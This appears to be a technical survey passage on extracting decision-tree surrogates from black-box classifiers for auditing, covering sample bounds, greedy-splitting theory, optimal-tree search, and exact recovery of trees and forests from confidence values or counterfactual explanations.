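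The lemmas in the appendix do give explicit bounds, but these are far too loose for planning an audit. Lemma B.2 covers the shares the auditor uses to calculate the gain, such as the share of all inputs that lie below a threshold and get approved. For large enough n, her estimate of such a share is almost certainly within 4 log n / √n of the truth at every threshold. At n = 1,000 this margin is 0.87, which is nearly useless because a share must lie between 0 and 1. At n = 1,000,000 the margin is 0.055, while the lender's two best first splits, on income and on age, differ in gain by only 0.04.

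Even that comparison is too favorable, because the lemma bounds the error in the shares, and the proof requires much more accurate shares to bound the error in the gain. To keep a single term of the gain within 0.02 of its true value, it requires shares accurate to 0.02²/16, or 0.000025. The lemma's margin doesn't become that small until about 24 trillion queries, which would take roughly 77,000 years at ten queries a second.

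The bound for leaf labels is less extreme. The proof shows that the auditor gives a leaf the wrong label with probability at most

$$2\,|\mathcal Y|\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{18}\right)$$

where |𝒴| is the number of possible labels and Δ is the lead of the most common label over the next. With two labels and a 5% chance of failure, this requires about 7,900 queries for Δ = 0.1 and 100 times as many for Δ = 0.01.

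Δ is a difference between shares of all inputs, so a leaf that receives 1% of inputs can't have a Δ above 0.01, even if every input there has the same label. In a tree with 16 equally large leaves, Δ is at most 0.0625, and the formula gives about 20,000 queries to label one perfectly pure leaf. The number is this high because the proof assumes that the n queries are drawn from the whole of P, so few reach any particular leaf, whereas the algorithm sends n queries to each leaf. If Δ were measured within the leaf, it would be 1 for a pure leaf, and the formula would give about 80 queries.

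Research on data streams gives better figures for choosing between two splits. The table applies each rule to the lender's first split, where income has an observed lead of 0.04 and the chance of error is 5%.

| Rule | Queries at the root |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, as in Domingos and Hulten (not valid for Gini gain) | about 230 |
| Normal approximation, as in Zhou and Hooker | about 300 |
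| McDiarmid's inequality, as in Rutkowski and colleagues | about 60,000 |
| De Rosa's margin | about 220,000 |

The last two figures are high because they hold for any classifier and any P, including the least favourable. The normal approximation gives a much lower figure because it uses the variation the auditor observes in the answers, but it is reliable only when n is fairly large. It is probably the sensible choice for a real audit. Each of the four rules applies to a single node, and none covers the full search over thresholds, so a whole tree needs either more queries or a higher tolerance for error.

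Near-ties take many samples to resolve under all of these rules. Domingos and Hulten let their system split on the leading feature once ε is below a chosen limit, because they argue that the choice then makes little difference. That is reasonable if the tree is used only for prediction, but the choice may still matter a lot to an auditor who wants to know whether the first test is on income or on age.

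### How close do real trees get?

An auditor never sees T*, so she can't measure how far her tree is from it, but she can extract a second tree from fresh queries and compare the two. If both agree with T* on all but a fraction ε of inputs, they can disagree with each other on at most 2ε. If her two trees disagree on 10% of inputs, then at least one of them differs from T* on 5% or more. The comparison takes no more queries to the classifier, since she can run both trees on a million inputs on her own computer. Close agreement proves less, because both trees could have the same errors.

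The repeatability test on the diabetes model was a comparison of this kind, except that Bastani and colleagues compared the trees' nodes instead of their answers. The share of matching nodes rose from 52% to 67% with ten times as many queries. The theorem predicts such a rise, but two values of n aren't enough to show how fast the trees converge.

Counting matching nodes is also a much stricter test than the theorem's, because "age above 50" and "age above 51" count as different even though they give almost all patients the same result. A different choice at the root can prevent all the nodes below it from matching. The diabetes trees may therefore have agreed on far more than 67% of patients. But the node count is the fairer test for someone who reads the tree as an explanation.

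A looser criterion counts two trees as the same if they use the same features in the same places, even if their thresholds differ. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, applied it to trees extracted from random forests trained on two breast cancer datasets. They extracted a tree three splits deep from each forest 100 times. With 1,000 queries per tree, the most common arrangement of features appeared in 44 of the 100 trees on the first dataset and in only 11 on the second.

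The second dataset is harder because some of its features, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, measure nearly the same thing. Some of the trees split first on radius and others on perimeter.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues proposed comparing whole trees instead of single splits. They generated 100 candidate trees, grouped them by arrangement, and measured how well the best tree in each group matched the forest. They then increased the sample until a repeat was unlikely to favour a different group, or until the sample reached 100,000 inputs. The most common arrangement now appeared in all 100 repeats on the first dataset and in 94 on the second. This is encouraging for small trees, but as depth increases, the number of possible arrangements grows extremely fast and the best ones become harder to tell apart. The method also needs separate synthetic data to train the candidate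 trees, so the total number of queries is higher than the 100,000-input cap suggests.

### T* is not the classifier

Theorem 3.4 compares the extracted tree with T* and never with the classifier. The auditor's real interest is in how often her tree and the classifier f disagree, and that has two parts:

$$\Pr[\hat T(x)\ne f(x)]\;\le\;\Pr[\hat T(x)\ne T^*(x)]+\Pr[T^*(x)\ne f(x)]$$

The theorem guarantees that the first term on the right goes to zero as n grows. The second term depends on the classifier, P and the size of the tree, and more queries will not change it.

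An experiment in *Approximation Trees* shows that a surrogate tree can still disagree with the original model after sampling error has nearly disappeared. Zhou and colleagues trained one random forest on simulated data with five features, and extracted a five-layer tree from it 100 times at each of three limits on the number of queries per node. At limits of 10,000 and 100,000, the trees still varied in structure. At 1,000,000, all 100 had the same structure, so little sampling error remained. Yet the trees agreed with the forest on only about 95% of new inputs on average, and raising the limit had barely changed that. The remaining 5% disagreement is most likely because a five-layer greedy tree can't fully reproduce the forest.

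The error can be much larger. For the lender that adds income and age, with slightly more weight on income, T* with a single cut gets about a quarter of applicants wrong. The theorem applies in full to this lender, and it guarantees that an auditor with enough queries will extract a tree that gets the same quarter wrong.

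## When is the greedy tree a good copy of the classifier?

Suppose the lender approves an application when exactly one of income and age is above 0.5. It accepts young people with high incomes and older people with low incomes, and refuses everyone else. A tree with four leaves copies this rule exactly by testing income at 0.5 and then age at 0.5 on both branches. Greedy splitting doesn't find that tree. Under uniform queries, the lender approves half of the inputs below any income threshold and half of those above it, and the same goes for age. Every first cut therefore has zero gain, and an algorithm that stops when no split has any gain returns a single leaf with 50% fidelity. The demographic parity gap between age groups is also zero, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the rule either.

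This rule is called the parity, or exclusive or, of two features. Because all the first cuts tie at zero gain, it violates the uniqueness assumption of Theorem 3.4, and the theorem doesn't determine which tree the auditor will get from a finite sample. Her estimated gains won't be exactly zero, so the tree will make some first cut by chance, and this can lead to an accurate copy. Suppose the cut falls at income 0.1. Among applicants with incomes above 0.1, the lender approves 56% of those aged 0.5 or below and 44% of the rest, so a cut on age now has a gain of about 0.006. Further cuts then complete an exact copy with six leaves.

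A slight change to P also removes the tie. If 52% of the auditor's inputs have incomes above 0.5, the lender approves 48% of applicants above age 0.5 and 52% of the others. Cutting age at 0.5 gains 0.0008, and no other first cut gains as much. T* is now uniquely the four-leaf tree, so its fidelity rises from 50% to 100%. But the auditor needs many more queries to find it, because the two approval rates differ by only 4 percentage points. With 1,000 queries, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so she would need roughly 10,000 to detect it reliably.

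Chance helps much less when the features are yes-or-no questions, because each can be split in only one way. Suppose there are 384 such features, as many as in the diabetes records, all independent and evenly balanced, and the answer depends on the parity of two of them. A tree that breaks ties at random has about an 8% chance of using either of those two features in its first 15 splits.

### If every split helps a little

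*On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms* (Kearns and Mansour, 1996) gives a condition that rules out this kind of failure. For any distribution over the inputs, some single test must predict the classifier's answer with an error of at most 1/2 − γ. The advantage γ can be small; with γ = 0.01, the test only has to be right 51% of the time. Parity fails the condition at the root, where every single-feature test is right exactly half the time.

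When the condition holds, greedy splitting brings the tree's error below any chosen ε. The proof tracks the total impurity of the leaves, which is never smaller than the share of inputs the tree gets wrong. As long as the error is above ε, some split lowers the impurity by at least a minimum amount, which limits the number of splits needed. This limit depends on the impurity measure. The table shows the tree sizes that Kearns and Mansour proved sufficient, with the exponents for reducing a 49% error to 1%. The last column ignores the constant factor in O(·).

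| Splitting criterion | Sufficient number of leaves | Exponent for γ = ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, as in CART | (1/ε)^O(1/(γ²ε²)) | 100,000,000 |
| Entropy, as in C4.5 | (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)/γ²) | about 66,000 |
| 2√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of approvals | (1/ε)^O(1/γ²) | 10,000 |

Kearns and Mansour proposed the third criterion and showed that no decision tree algorithm can have a fundamentally better bound. But even with that criterion, the sufficient tree size is 100 to the power of 10,000. The result helps explain why greedy splitting can work at all, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether a tree small enough to read will be a good copy of the classifier.

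The condition is also hard to check in advance. Kearns and Mansour noted that it needs to hold only for the distributions that arise as the tree grows, and that this weaker version holds if and only if the algorithm performs well. An auditor would therefore grow the tree to find out whether her classifier satisfies it.

A small advantage at every split also doesn't ensure that a small tree exists. Suppose a lender asks 15 yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least eight yeses. Each question is informative, but if all combinations of answers are equally likely, no tree four tests deep can agree with the lender on more than about 66% of them, because the other 11 answers can still change the result. Kearns and Mansour used the same kind of rule to show that the size of the tree needed for an error below 25% can grow exponentially with the number of questions. A linear surrogate,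 which *Interpreting Random Forests* compares with its trees, could express the rule with 15 equal weights and a cut-off.

### How much larger than necessary?

If the classifier really is a small tree, one can ask how many leaves greedy splitting needs to copy it. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, answered this for yes-or-no features under uniform inputs. They mainly studied a method that splits on the feature with the greatest influence. The influence of feature i is the probability that the classifier's answer changes when that feature alone changes:

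$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)=\Pr_x\big[f(x)\ne f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

Here x^⊕i is the input x with its i-th feature flipped between yes and no. In the parity example, flipping either relevant feature always changes the answer, so both have influence 1 and every other feature has influence 0. Splitting on influence finds the four-leaf tree immediately.

For any classifier that some tree with s leaves computes exactly, this method reaches an error of at most ε with no more than

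$$s^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\varepsilon))}$$

leaves. Blanc and colleagues built the proof on an earlier inequality, which states that a tree with s leaves always has a feature with influence of at least 4p(1 − p)/log s, where p is the share of approvals and the logarithm is to base 2. If a 16-leaf classifier approves half of its inputs, for example, flipping some feature changes at least a quarter of its answers. The method therefore always has a reasonably useful split available.

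For some classifiers, the greedy method must grow s^Ω̃(log s) leaves, where Ω̃ means "at least roughly", ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. This grows faster than any fixed power of s, such as s², because the exponent itself increases with s. The growth is still slower than exponential as long as some error is allowed. For a perfect copy, Blanc and colleagues constructed classifiers that force the method to grow a number of leaves exponential in s.

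CART splits on Gini gain, so it has no such upper bound for classifiers in general, as parity shows. It does better with monotone classifiers, where raising a given feature can only move the answer in one direction. For example, a lending classifier is monotone in income if a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. With yes-or-no features and uniform inputs, the feature with the largest gain in a monotone classifier also has the most influence, so CART chooses the same feature as the influence method.

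Earlier researchers had hoped that monotone classifiers would be easy. Fiat and Pechyony showed in 2004 that greedy splitting builds the smallest possible exact tree for any rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. They conjectured that something similar holds for all monotone functions, and Lee later conjectured that a fixed power of s would be enough if a small error is allowed. Blanc and colleagues disproved both conjectures. They found monotone classifiers for which every impurity-based rule, including CART, needs at least

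$$s^{\tilde\Omega((\log s)^{1/4})}$$

leaves. The table compares these growth rates, again ignoring constants.

| Leaves in the smallest tree, s | s^((log s)^(1/4)) | s² | s^(log s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 256 | about 11,000 | 65,536 | about 10^19 |
| 65,536 | about 4.3 billion | about 4.3 billion | about 10^77 |

The monotone lower bound exceeds s² only when s is above 65,536. It refutes Lee's conjecture but reveals little about 16-leaf trees, and the hidden constants could move these figures either way. Fiat and Pechyony's positive result may be just as discouraging for an auditor, because it applies to the lender with 15 questions, for which the smallest exact tree has 12,870 leaves.

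### When the classifier is not a small tree

An auditor can at best expect some small tree to come close to a neural network or a random forest, rather than match it exactly. Learning theorists call this the agnostic case, and they write opt_s for the error of the best tree with s leaves. The lender with the slanted boundary approves whenever income and age add up to more than 1. A tree that divides income into eight equal strips and cuts age once in each has 16 leaves and an error of 1/32, so opt_16 for this lender is at most about 3%.

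Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020) proved the main positive result for greedy splitting in this case in *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction*. If the classifier is monotone and the features are independent under P, a greedy tree with s^Õ((log s)/ε²) leaves has an error of at most opt_s + ε. Õ is the upper-bound counterpart of Ω̃. The theorem covers CART and numerical features if opt_s refers to the best balanced tree, so it applies to the lender with the slanted boundary. But the tree size it allows is enormous, with an exponent of 400 before constants when s = 16 and ε = 0.1.

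The choice of P affects whether the independence condition holds. TREPAN's inputs satisfy the condition because TREPAN draws each feature separately. A mixture of several Gaussians usually doesn't, because an applicant's age affects which Gaussian they probably came from, and that gives information about their income.

Blanc and colleagues also proved that, for some monotone classifiers, a tree with s leaves agrees with the classifier on at least 99% of inputs, while greedy trees have a fidelity of at most 51% until they reach s^(Ω̃(log s)) leaves. This is more worrying than parity because monotone rules are common in real data. If a greedy tree has poor fidelity, an auditor can't tell whether the classifier is too complicated for any small tree or the algorithm missed a good one. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues similarly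 criticized greedy methods for giving no indication of how far a tree is from the best one.

The auditor can find out whether a larger greedy tree would help without building all of it. *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for finding the label that a large greedy tree would assign to an input. The method chooses splits only along that input's path and a few other random paths. Repeating this for a set of test inputs gives an estimate of the whole tree's error. A balanced tree with a million leaves has about a million splits, but 100 test inputs pass through at most 2,000 of them. The method saves little work when the tree is small enough for a person to read, and it estimates the error of the greedy tree, not of the best tree.

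### Does a slight perturbation always help?

The small change to P that helped the auditor at the start of this section is an example of smoothed analysis, which means changing the input distribution slightly at random and checking whether the bad cases disappear. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach proved that the bad cases disappear for any classifier that depends on only k yes-or-no features. After a random change to how often each feature is "yes", greedy splitting finds a perfect copy of depth k. They conjectured that a similar result holds for every classifier that is a tree of depth k. Such a tree can use far more than k features because different branches can test different ones.

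Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) refuted the conjecture in *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting*. A hypothetical lender illustrates the idea behind their counterexample. The lender checks eight documents but counts only one of them for each applicant. Three switches determine which document counts, and each switch is the parity of several other features. A good tree computes the switches first and then tests only the one document that counts.

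A greedy tree does this in the wrong order. Each document decides the answer for about one applicant in eight, so testing it gives a modest gain. Testing a feature behind a switch gives almost no gain, because the result of a parity is very hard to predict from one of its features. The greedy tree therefore tests document after document before it tests the features that determine which one matters. In the general construction, a tree of depth proportional to k computes the classifier, but greedy trees have substantial error until their depth reaches 2^k. This holds for every distribution in which the features are independent and none is nearly always "yes" or nearly always "no", so no small perturbation of the distribution can help.

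Blanc and colleagues also showed that the result for k features fails if the classifier only approximately depends on those features. This is more realistic for a trained model, which usually gives every feature a little weight. Still, few lenders are likely to use parities by accident. A rule in which one entry decides which others count is much more plausible, for example when a loan's type determines which documents the lender checks. Greedy splitting may work on such a rule without the parities.

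### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary machine learning starts from a fixed set of records, which usually makes measuring a feature's influence infeasible because it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. Among 404 records with 20 balanced, independent yes-or-no features, we would expect fewer than two pairs that differ in a single feature. An auditor can create such pairs by changing one entry in an applicant's record and querying the lender's classifier again. Kearns and Mansour thought that the need for queries severely limited an algorithm's practical use, but an auditor already has query access.

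Estimating influence takes more queries than estimating gain, because the same 1,000 answers can be used to calculate the gain of every feature, while each influence needs its own changed inputs. For a lender with two features, 100 starting inputs require 300 queries. With 384 features, they require 38,500 at a single node, and an influence of 0.25 still has a standard error of about 0.04. If the classifier is monotone, the extra queries may be pointless, since CART would choose the same feature without them. A sensible compromise is to estimate influence at nodes where no split has a clear gain but the answers are still mixed, as happens with parity.

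Auditors can also use influence without a tree. The influence of a feature such as sex is the share of applicants for whom the classifier's decision would change if only that feature changed. In the parity example, both relevant features have an influence of 100%, although neither produces any gap in approval rates.

The theory is hard to apply to real records. Changing only one feature can create impossible applicants, as TREPAN's independent draws can. The theorems also cover only yes-or-no features with uniform inputs. For a numerical feature such as income, the auditor could measure influence by replacing the value with a fresh draw, but a high influence would mean only that income matters. She would still have to find the threshold for the split.

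Even with perfect estimates, always choosing the most influential feature can produce a tree far larger than necessary. In *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem by trying several of the most influential features at each node. Their algorithm returns a tree with only s leaves and an error of at most opt_s + ε, and the classifier doesn't have to be monotone. An auditor needs a small tree, so this may be the most relevant guarantee for her, although it again assumes uniform yes-or-no inputs.

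The algorithm works because removing the least influential tests from a tree changes few of its answers. If the classifier is itself a tree with s leaves, removing every test whose influence is below τ changes at most a fraction τ · log s of the answers. At most (log s)/τ features can have an influence of τ or more, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. For s = 16 and τ = 0.01, at most 4% of the answers change and up to 400 features remain. This might exclude none of the 384 features in the diabetes records, but it would exclude most of a set of 10,000. If the classifier is only close to a small tree, too many features could have an influence of τ or more, so the algorithm uses influence averaged over small random changes to the input.

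The running time grows slightly faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. *Open Problem* (2022) asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for this setting.

### Looking at features together

Parity defeats Gini gain because each feature is useless alone and the two together determine the answer. One remedy is to score features in combination. In *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) coded yes and no as +1 and −1 and gave feature i the score

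$$\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\le d}(1-\delta)^{|S|}\;\mathbb E\Big[f(x)\prod_{j\in S}x_j\Big]^2$$

The sum runs over all groups S of at most d features that include i. Each term measures how well the product of the group's features matches the classifier's answer, also coded as +1 or −1. The factor with δ gives larger groups less weight. With d = 1, the criterion ranks features the same way Gini gain does under uniform inputs. With d = 2, it also includes pairs, and in the parity example the product of the relevant pair matches the answer perfectly.

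For every classifier on uniform yes-or-no inputs, a tree built this way with s^Õ((log s)²/ε²) leaves has an error of at most a constant multiple of opt_s, plus ε. The multiple weakens the guarantee because, if opt_s is 10% and the constant is 3, the tree may be wrong on 30% of inputs. But the method needs no special queries, since the auditor can calculate every term from the same random inputs and answers.

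Computing time is the main obstacle. With 384 features there are 73,536 pairs and over 9 million groups of three, and the theorem requires much larger groups. An auditor could reasonably check all the pairs at the root. She would catch a strong parity of two features, but some other pairs would also look mildly informative by chance.

### Keeping several candidate splits

A simpler alternative is Top-k, which Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning*. At each node, it tries the k features with the highest gains, builds the best tree it can below each of them, and keeps the most accurate result. Top-k is ordinary greedy splitting when k = 1, and it finds the best possible tree of the given depth when k equals the number of features.

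Trying one extra candidate feature at each split can make the tree much more accurate. Suppose a label equals the parity of two features 98% of the time and copies a third feature the other 2% of the time. The third feature is the only one with any gain, so greedy splitting puts it at the root. With a depth limit of two, the resulting tree is 51% accurate. Top-2 also tries one of the parity features at the root and finds a tree that is 99% accurate. Blanc and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind exists between k and k + 1 for every k. They acknowledged that such examples are somewhat unnatural, and proved a related result for monotone data, where the larger k has to exceed the smaller one by at least the depth of the tree.

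Experiments with Top-k on real datasets compared k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16. Larger values of k gave significantly higher test accuracy, and in some cases Top-8 was about as accurate as DL8.5, a program that searches for the optimal tree. Top-k also handled larger problems than two other optimal-tree programs, MurTree and GOSDT. The experiments measured how well the trees predict true labels rather than how well they imitate another model. The search works the same way when the labels are a classifier's answers, so a larger k would probably improve fidelity too, though the size of the improvement might differ.

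The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how she samples. A greedy tree four tests deep has 15 nodes to split, while Top-2 considers up to 85 nodes and Top-8 up to 4,369. If she makes 1,000 fresh queries at each node, the greedy tree takes 15,000 queries, Top-2 up to 85,000 and Top-8 up to about 4.4 million. She can avoid this increase by labelling one large pool of inputs and running the whole search on it, although fewer inputs will then reach the lower nodes.

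### Searching for the best surrogate

The auditor could also search for the best tree of a given size instead of splitting greedily. Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem. According to Blanc and colleagues (2023), optimal-tree programs can handle many real datasets with hundreds of records and features if the tree is at most about five tests deep. A readable surrogate is usually that shallow, but a typical extraction makes thousands of queries, which may produce too many records for these programs.

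*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) credits exact tree-building algorithms with making trees more useful as global surrogates. In their 2026 survey, Vidal and Ferry point out that existing solvers could be reused to build surrogates by replacing the true labels with the black box's outputs. The auditor would get the best available trade-off between fidelity and size on her sample, and she could add requirements such as a maximum depth or a monotone response to income. Vidal and Ferry distinguish this from exact reconstruction, which requires the surrogate to match the model on every possible input.

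McTavish and colleagues sped up the search by several orders of magnitude by using a boosted ensemble of trees as a reference model. They considered only thresholds that the ensemble used, limited the depth of the tree, and stopped working on a branch once it made no more mistakes than the ensemble did there. An outside auditor can't see the thresholds inside the lender's model, but she could train her own ensemble on its outputs and use that as the reference.

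The first shortcut comes with a limit on the tree's error. Suppose the search adds a penalty λ for every leaf, and some single tree reproduces the predictions of the ensemble retrained on the reduced set of thresholds. The best tree the search can find then has an error on the sample that exceeds that ensemble's by at most λ times the number of leaves it saves compared with the reproduction. If λ = 0.005, the best tree has 16 leaves and the reproduction has 40, the excess is at most 0.005 × 24 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. If the auditor's retrained ensemble agrees with the lender on 98% of her queries, the 16-leaf tree agrees on at least 86% of them.

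An auditor can also use an optimal tree to find out why a greedy one failed. Suppose the greedy tree matches the classifier on 70% of her queries. If the optimal tree of the same size matches on 95%, greedy splitting was the problem, and she should use the optimal tree instead. She should first check it on fresh queries, because an exhaustive search can fit chance patterns in the sample. If the optimal tree also matches on only about 70%, she needs a larger tree or a different kind of surrogate.

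## When can a classifier be recovered exactly?

An exact copy of a classifier gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. Researchers call this functional equivalence. If f is the classifier, f̂ is the copy and 𝒳 is the set of all possible inputs, it requires

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal X$$

This condition doesn't depend on the query distribution P, so a copy that is wrong about one applicant in a million fails it. The two models may still differ internally. For example, a single tree can be functionally equivalent to a random forest. With an exact copy, an auditor could answer any question that depends only on the classifier's outputs, including the demographic parity gap under any P, without sending another query.

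Exact recovery can take many queries when the classifier returns only labels, because the auditor can't detect a small leaf until a query lands in it. Suppose income and age are scaled from 0 to 1, and a lender approves everyone with an income above 0.6 except applicants with incomes between 0.70 and 0.71 and ages between 0.30 and 0.31. Only about 1 in 10,000 uniformly random queries lands in that exception, so the auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding it. If she finds no exception, she could still have missed an even smaller leaf.

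A classifier is easier to recover exactly when its features are all yes-or-no. Twenty such features allow only about a million inputs, and at ten queries a second the auditor could send every one in 29 hours. She needs far fewer queries if the classifier is a shallow tree, because a leaf four tests deep holds one input in 16. Kushilevitz and Mansour published a method in 1991 that recovers such trees exactly from labels. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that the method doesn't extend to numerical features.

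### Confidence values that identify leaves

Tramèr and colleagues got further by using confidence values as well as labels. In 2016, companies such as BigML and Amazon let customers train models online, and most of these services returned a confidence value with each label. In a decision tree, this value comes from the training records in the leaf, so all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same value. If no two leaves share both a label and a confidence value, the pair identifies the leaf.

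This helps because a leaf is a box. If two inputs differ only in income and reach the same leaf, every income between theirs leads there too, so nothing can be hiding in the gap. Two matching labels prove no such thing. The search for the boxes goes as follows:

1. Send a random input and note which leaf it reaches.
2. For each numerical feature, try the lowest and highest values. If the leaf changes, find the thresholds by repeatedly halving the interval.
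3. For each categorical feature, try every category.
4. Record the limits of the leaf, then repeat from an input in each new leaf found along the way.

Finding one threshold to within a thousandth of the feature's range takes about ten queries. Of the eight trees tested from BigML's public gallery, a credit tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries to extract and a tax tree with 318 leaves took 101,057. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the prediction at the node where a missing feature stopped the tree from going further. Tramèr and colleagues used this to reduce the totals to 1,150 and 29,609 by starting with an empty input and filling in one feature at a time.

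The search can fail when leaves share an identifier. One tree for detecting spam had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct identifiers. A copy extracted without incomplete inputs agreed with the tree on 100% of uniformly drawn test inputs but on only 87.2% of the emails in the dataset, probably because real emails cluster in leaves that uniform draws rarely reach. Testing on real data can't establish equivalence either, because it can miss branches that real inputs seldom follow, as Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that use explanations.

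An owner could also block the search by rounding the confidence values. Rounding to three or four decimal places was enough for most of the classification trees. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test trees that return only labels, and suspected random forests would be harder to copy.

### Asking for the nearest different answer

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recovered random forests exactly with the help of counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what change would have led to a different answer. It is optimal if no smaller change would do. For an input x and a region E that the auditor chooses, the optimal counterfactual is

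$$x'\in\arg\min_{z\in E,\; f(z)\ne f(x)} d(x,z)$$

where d measures distance. The auditor learns from it that the answer changes at x' and that it changes nowhere closer to x within the region. If the owner reports that no counterfactual exists in E, she learns that the whole region has one answer. This rules out even the leaves that are too small to find by sampling.

Their algorithm, the Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA), divides the input space until every region has a single answer:

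1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. Query the centre of a region and ask for the nearest input in that region with a different answer.
3. If there is one, cut the region at the new value of the feature that changed, and add both parts to the list of regions to explore. If several features changed, cut on each.
4. If there is none, turn the region into a leaf with the centre's label.
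5. Continue until no region is left to explore.

When the algorithm finishes, the leaves cover the whole input space, and the owner has confirmed that the classifier gives only one answer within each leaf, so the copy matches the classifier on every input. The argument applies to single trees, random forests and boosted trees, since all of them change their answers only at thresholds on individual features. An auditor who runs out of queries still gets a usable tree, because the algorithm gives each unexplored region a provisional label.

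### An example with two thresholds

Suppose a lender refers every applicant whose age is above 0.7 to a loan officer. It approves the remaining applicants if their income is above 0.6 and refuses them otherwise. The table shows how the algorithm runs on this rule.

| Query | Region | Centre (income, age) | Answer | Nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all inputs | 0.5, 0.5 | refuse | income at 0.6 |
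| 2 | income up to 0.6 | 0.3, 0.5 | refuse | age at 0.7 |
| 3 | income above 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5 | approve | age at 0.7 |
| 4 | income up to 0.6, age up to 0.7 | 0.3, 0.35 | refuse | none |
| 5 | income up to 0.6, age above 0.7 | 0.3, 0.85 | refer | none |
| 6 | income above 0.6, age up to 0.7 | 0.8, 0.35 | approve | none |
| 7 | income above 0.6, age above 0.7 | 0.8, 0.85 | refer | none |

The copy is exact, but it has four leaves when three would be enough, because it splits the referrals by income unnecessarily. The algorithm cut on income first only because that threshold was closer to the centre. Someone who already knew the rule could prove it in five queries by cutting on age first, using one query for each of the two thresholds and one for each of the three leaves.

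The competitive ratio measures this disadvantage. It divides the number of queries an algorithm makes by the smallest number that someone who already knew the classifier would need, and takes the worst case over all classifiers. With one threshold on each of two features, the ratio is 7/5, or 1.4. For n thresholds, of which s_i are on feature i, the formula that Khouna and colleagues proved simplifies to

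$$C=\frac{2\prod_i (s_i+1)-1}{2n+1}$$

The numerator is the number of queries for a full grid, in which every threshold cuts through the entire input space. With 15 thresholds, the ratio is 1 if they are all on one feature, about 66 if they are spread evenly over five features, and about 2,100 if each is on a different feature. Moving the query away from the centre doesn't help. Khouna and colleagues proved that no algorithm that keeps dividing regions in this way has a better ratio, though a different kind of algorithm might.

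In their experiments, exact recovery took far fewer queries than the worst case. On the COMPAS data, it took an average of 74 queries for forests of five trees and 148 for forests of 50 trees, which had about 9,150 nodes. Two earlier methods, CF and DualCF, train an ordinary surrogate on counterfactuals. With 3,000 queries each, their surrogates matched the forests on 98% to 100% of test inputs, but neither method could certify that any copy was exact. For single trees, TRA usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues, although the gap was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

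CF and DualCF often produced better copies from rough counterfactuals than from optimal ones, probably because the rough ones were more varied. Optimal counterfactuals are useful mainly to algorithms that rely on the guarantee that no closer input changes the classifier's answer.

The COMPAS result is less surprising given that the data have only five features, three of them yes-or-no, which means much of a 9,150-node forest must be redundant. Each cut adds two queries, so 148 queries correspond to a copy with about 74 leaves. That is tiny for an exact copy of 50 trees, but an auditor would find it much harder to read than a 16-leaf surrogate.

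A bigger problem is that few owners would answer such queries. The owner has to find the nearest counterfactual inside any region the auditor names and report it honestly. In the experiments, an optimisation program did this with full access to the model. A lender that explains its refusals might suggest one useful change, without promising that it is the smallest. An owner who gives optimal answers for arbitrary regions also reveals the whole decision rule, and could simply hand over the model instead.

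### Finding out less than everything

An auditor with a single question may not need a complete copy of the classifier. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies audits that test whether a given feature has any influence on the classifier's answer. For decision trees, it assumes that the owner returns each label along with the path, which is the list of tests applied to the input.

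If the feature is on the path, the auditor reports it and stops. Otherwise she picks a test on the path at random, changes the input so that it takes the other branch, and queries again, avoiding paths she has already seen. On a 188-node tree trained on census income data, in which three nodes tested gender, this took 11 queries on average. Sending random pairs of inputs that differed only in gender took 248. On a larger tree that predicted credit defaults, the averages were 54 and 905.

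These figures are for finding a feature that the tree uses. To show that a feature is absent, the auditor has to see every path, so a tree with 1,000 leaves takes at least 1,000 queries. The method can also raise false alarms. It reports any feature that appears on a path, but a test on gender makes no difference if both branches lead to the same label. The auditor should then test pairs of inputs that differ only in gender.

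One optimal counterfactual is enough to recover a linear classifier exactly, provided the auditor already knows that it is linear. For example, the lender approves applicants when income and age add up to more than 1. For an applicant with income 0.3 and age 0.5, the nearest approval is just past income 0.4 and age 0.6. Both values rise by the same amount, so both features have the same weight. A feature with no weight wouldn't have changed.

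Other explanations may reveal much less. An anchor is a box around an applicant in which nearly all inputs get the same answer. Yadav and colleagues showed that a truthful anchor can extend only away from the decision boundary, and then the auditor learns no more than she would from the label alone. Typical anchors were more informative in their experiments and more than halved the queries needed to learn one linear model.

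### Checking a copy against the original

An auditor who can read two trees can easily check whether they are equivalent. She takes each pair of leaves with different labels, one from each tree, and checks whether their boxes overlap. The trees are equivalent if no such pair overlaps. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have at most a million pairs, and the work grows in proportion to the number of pairs and features.

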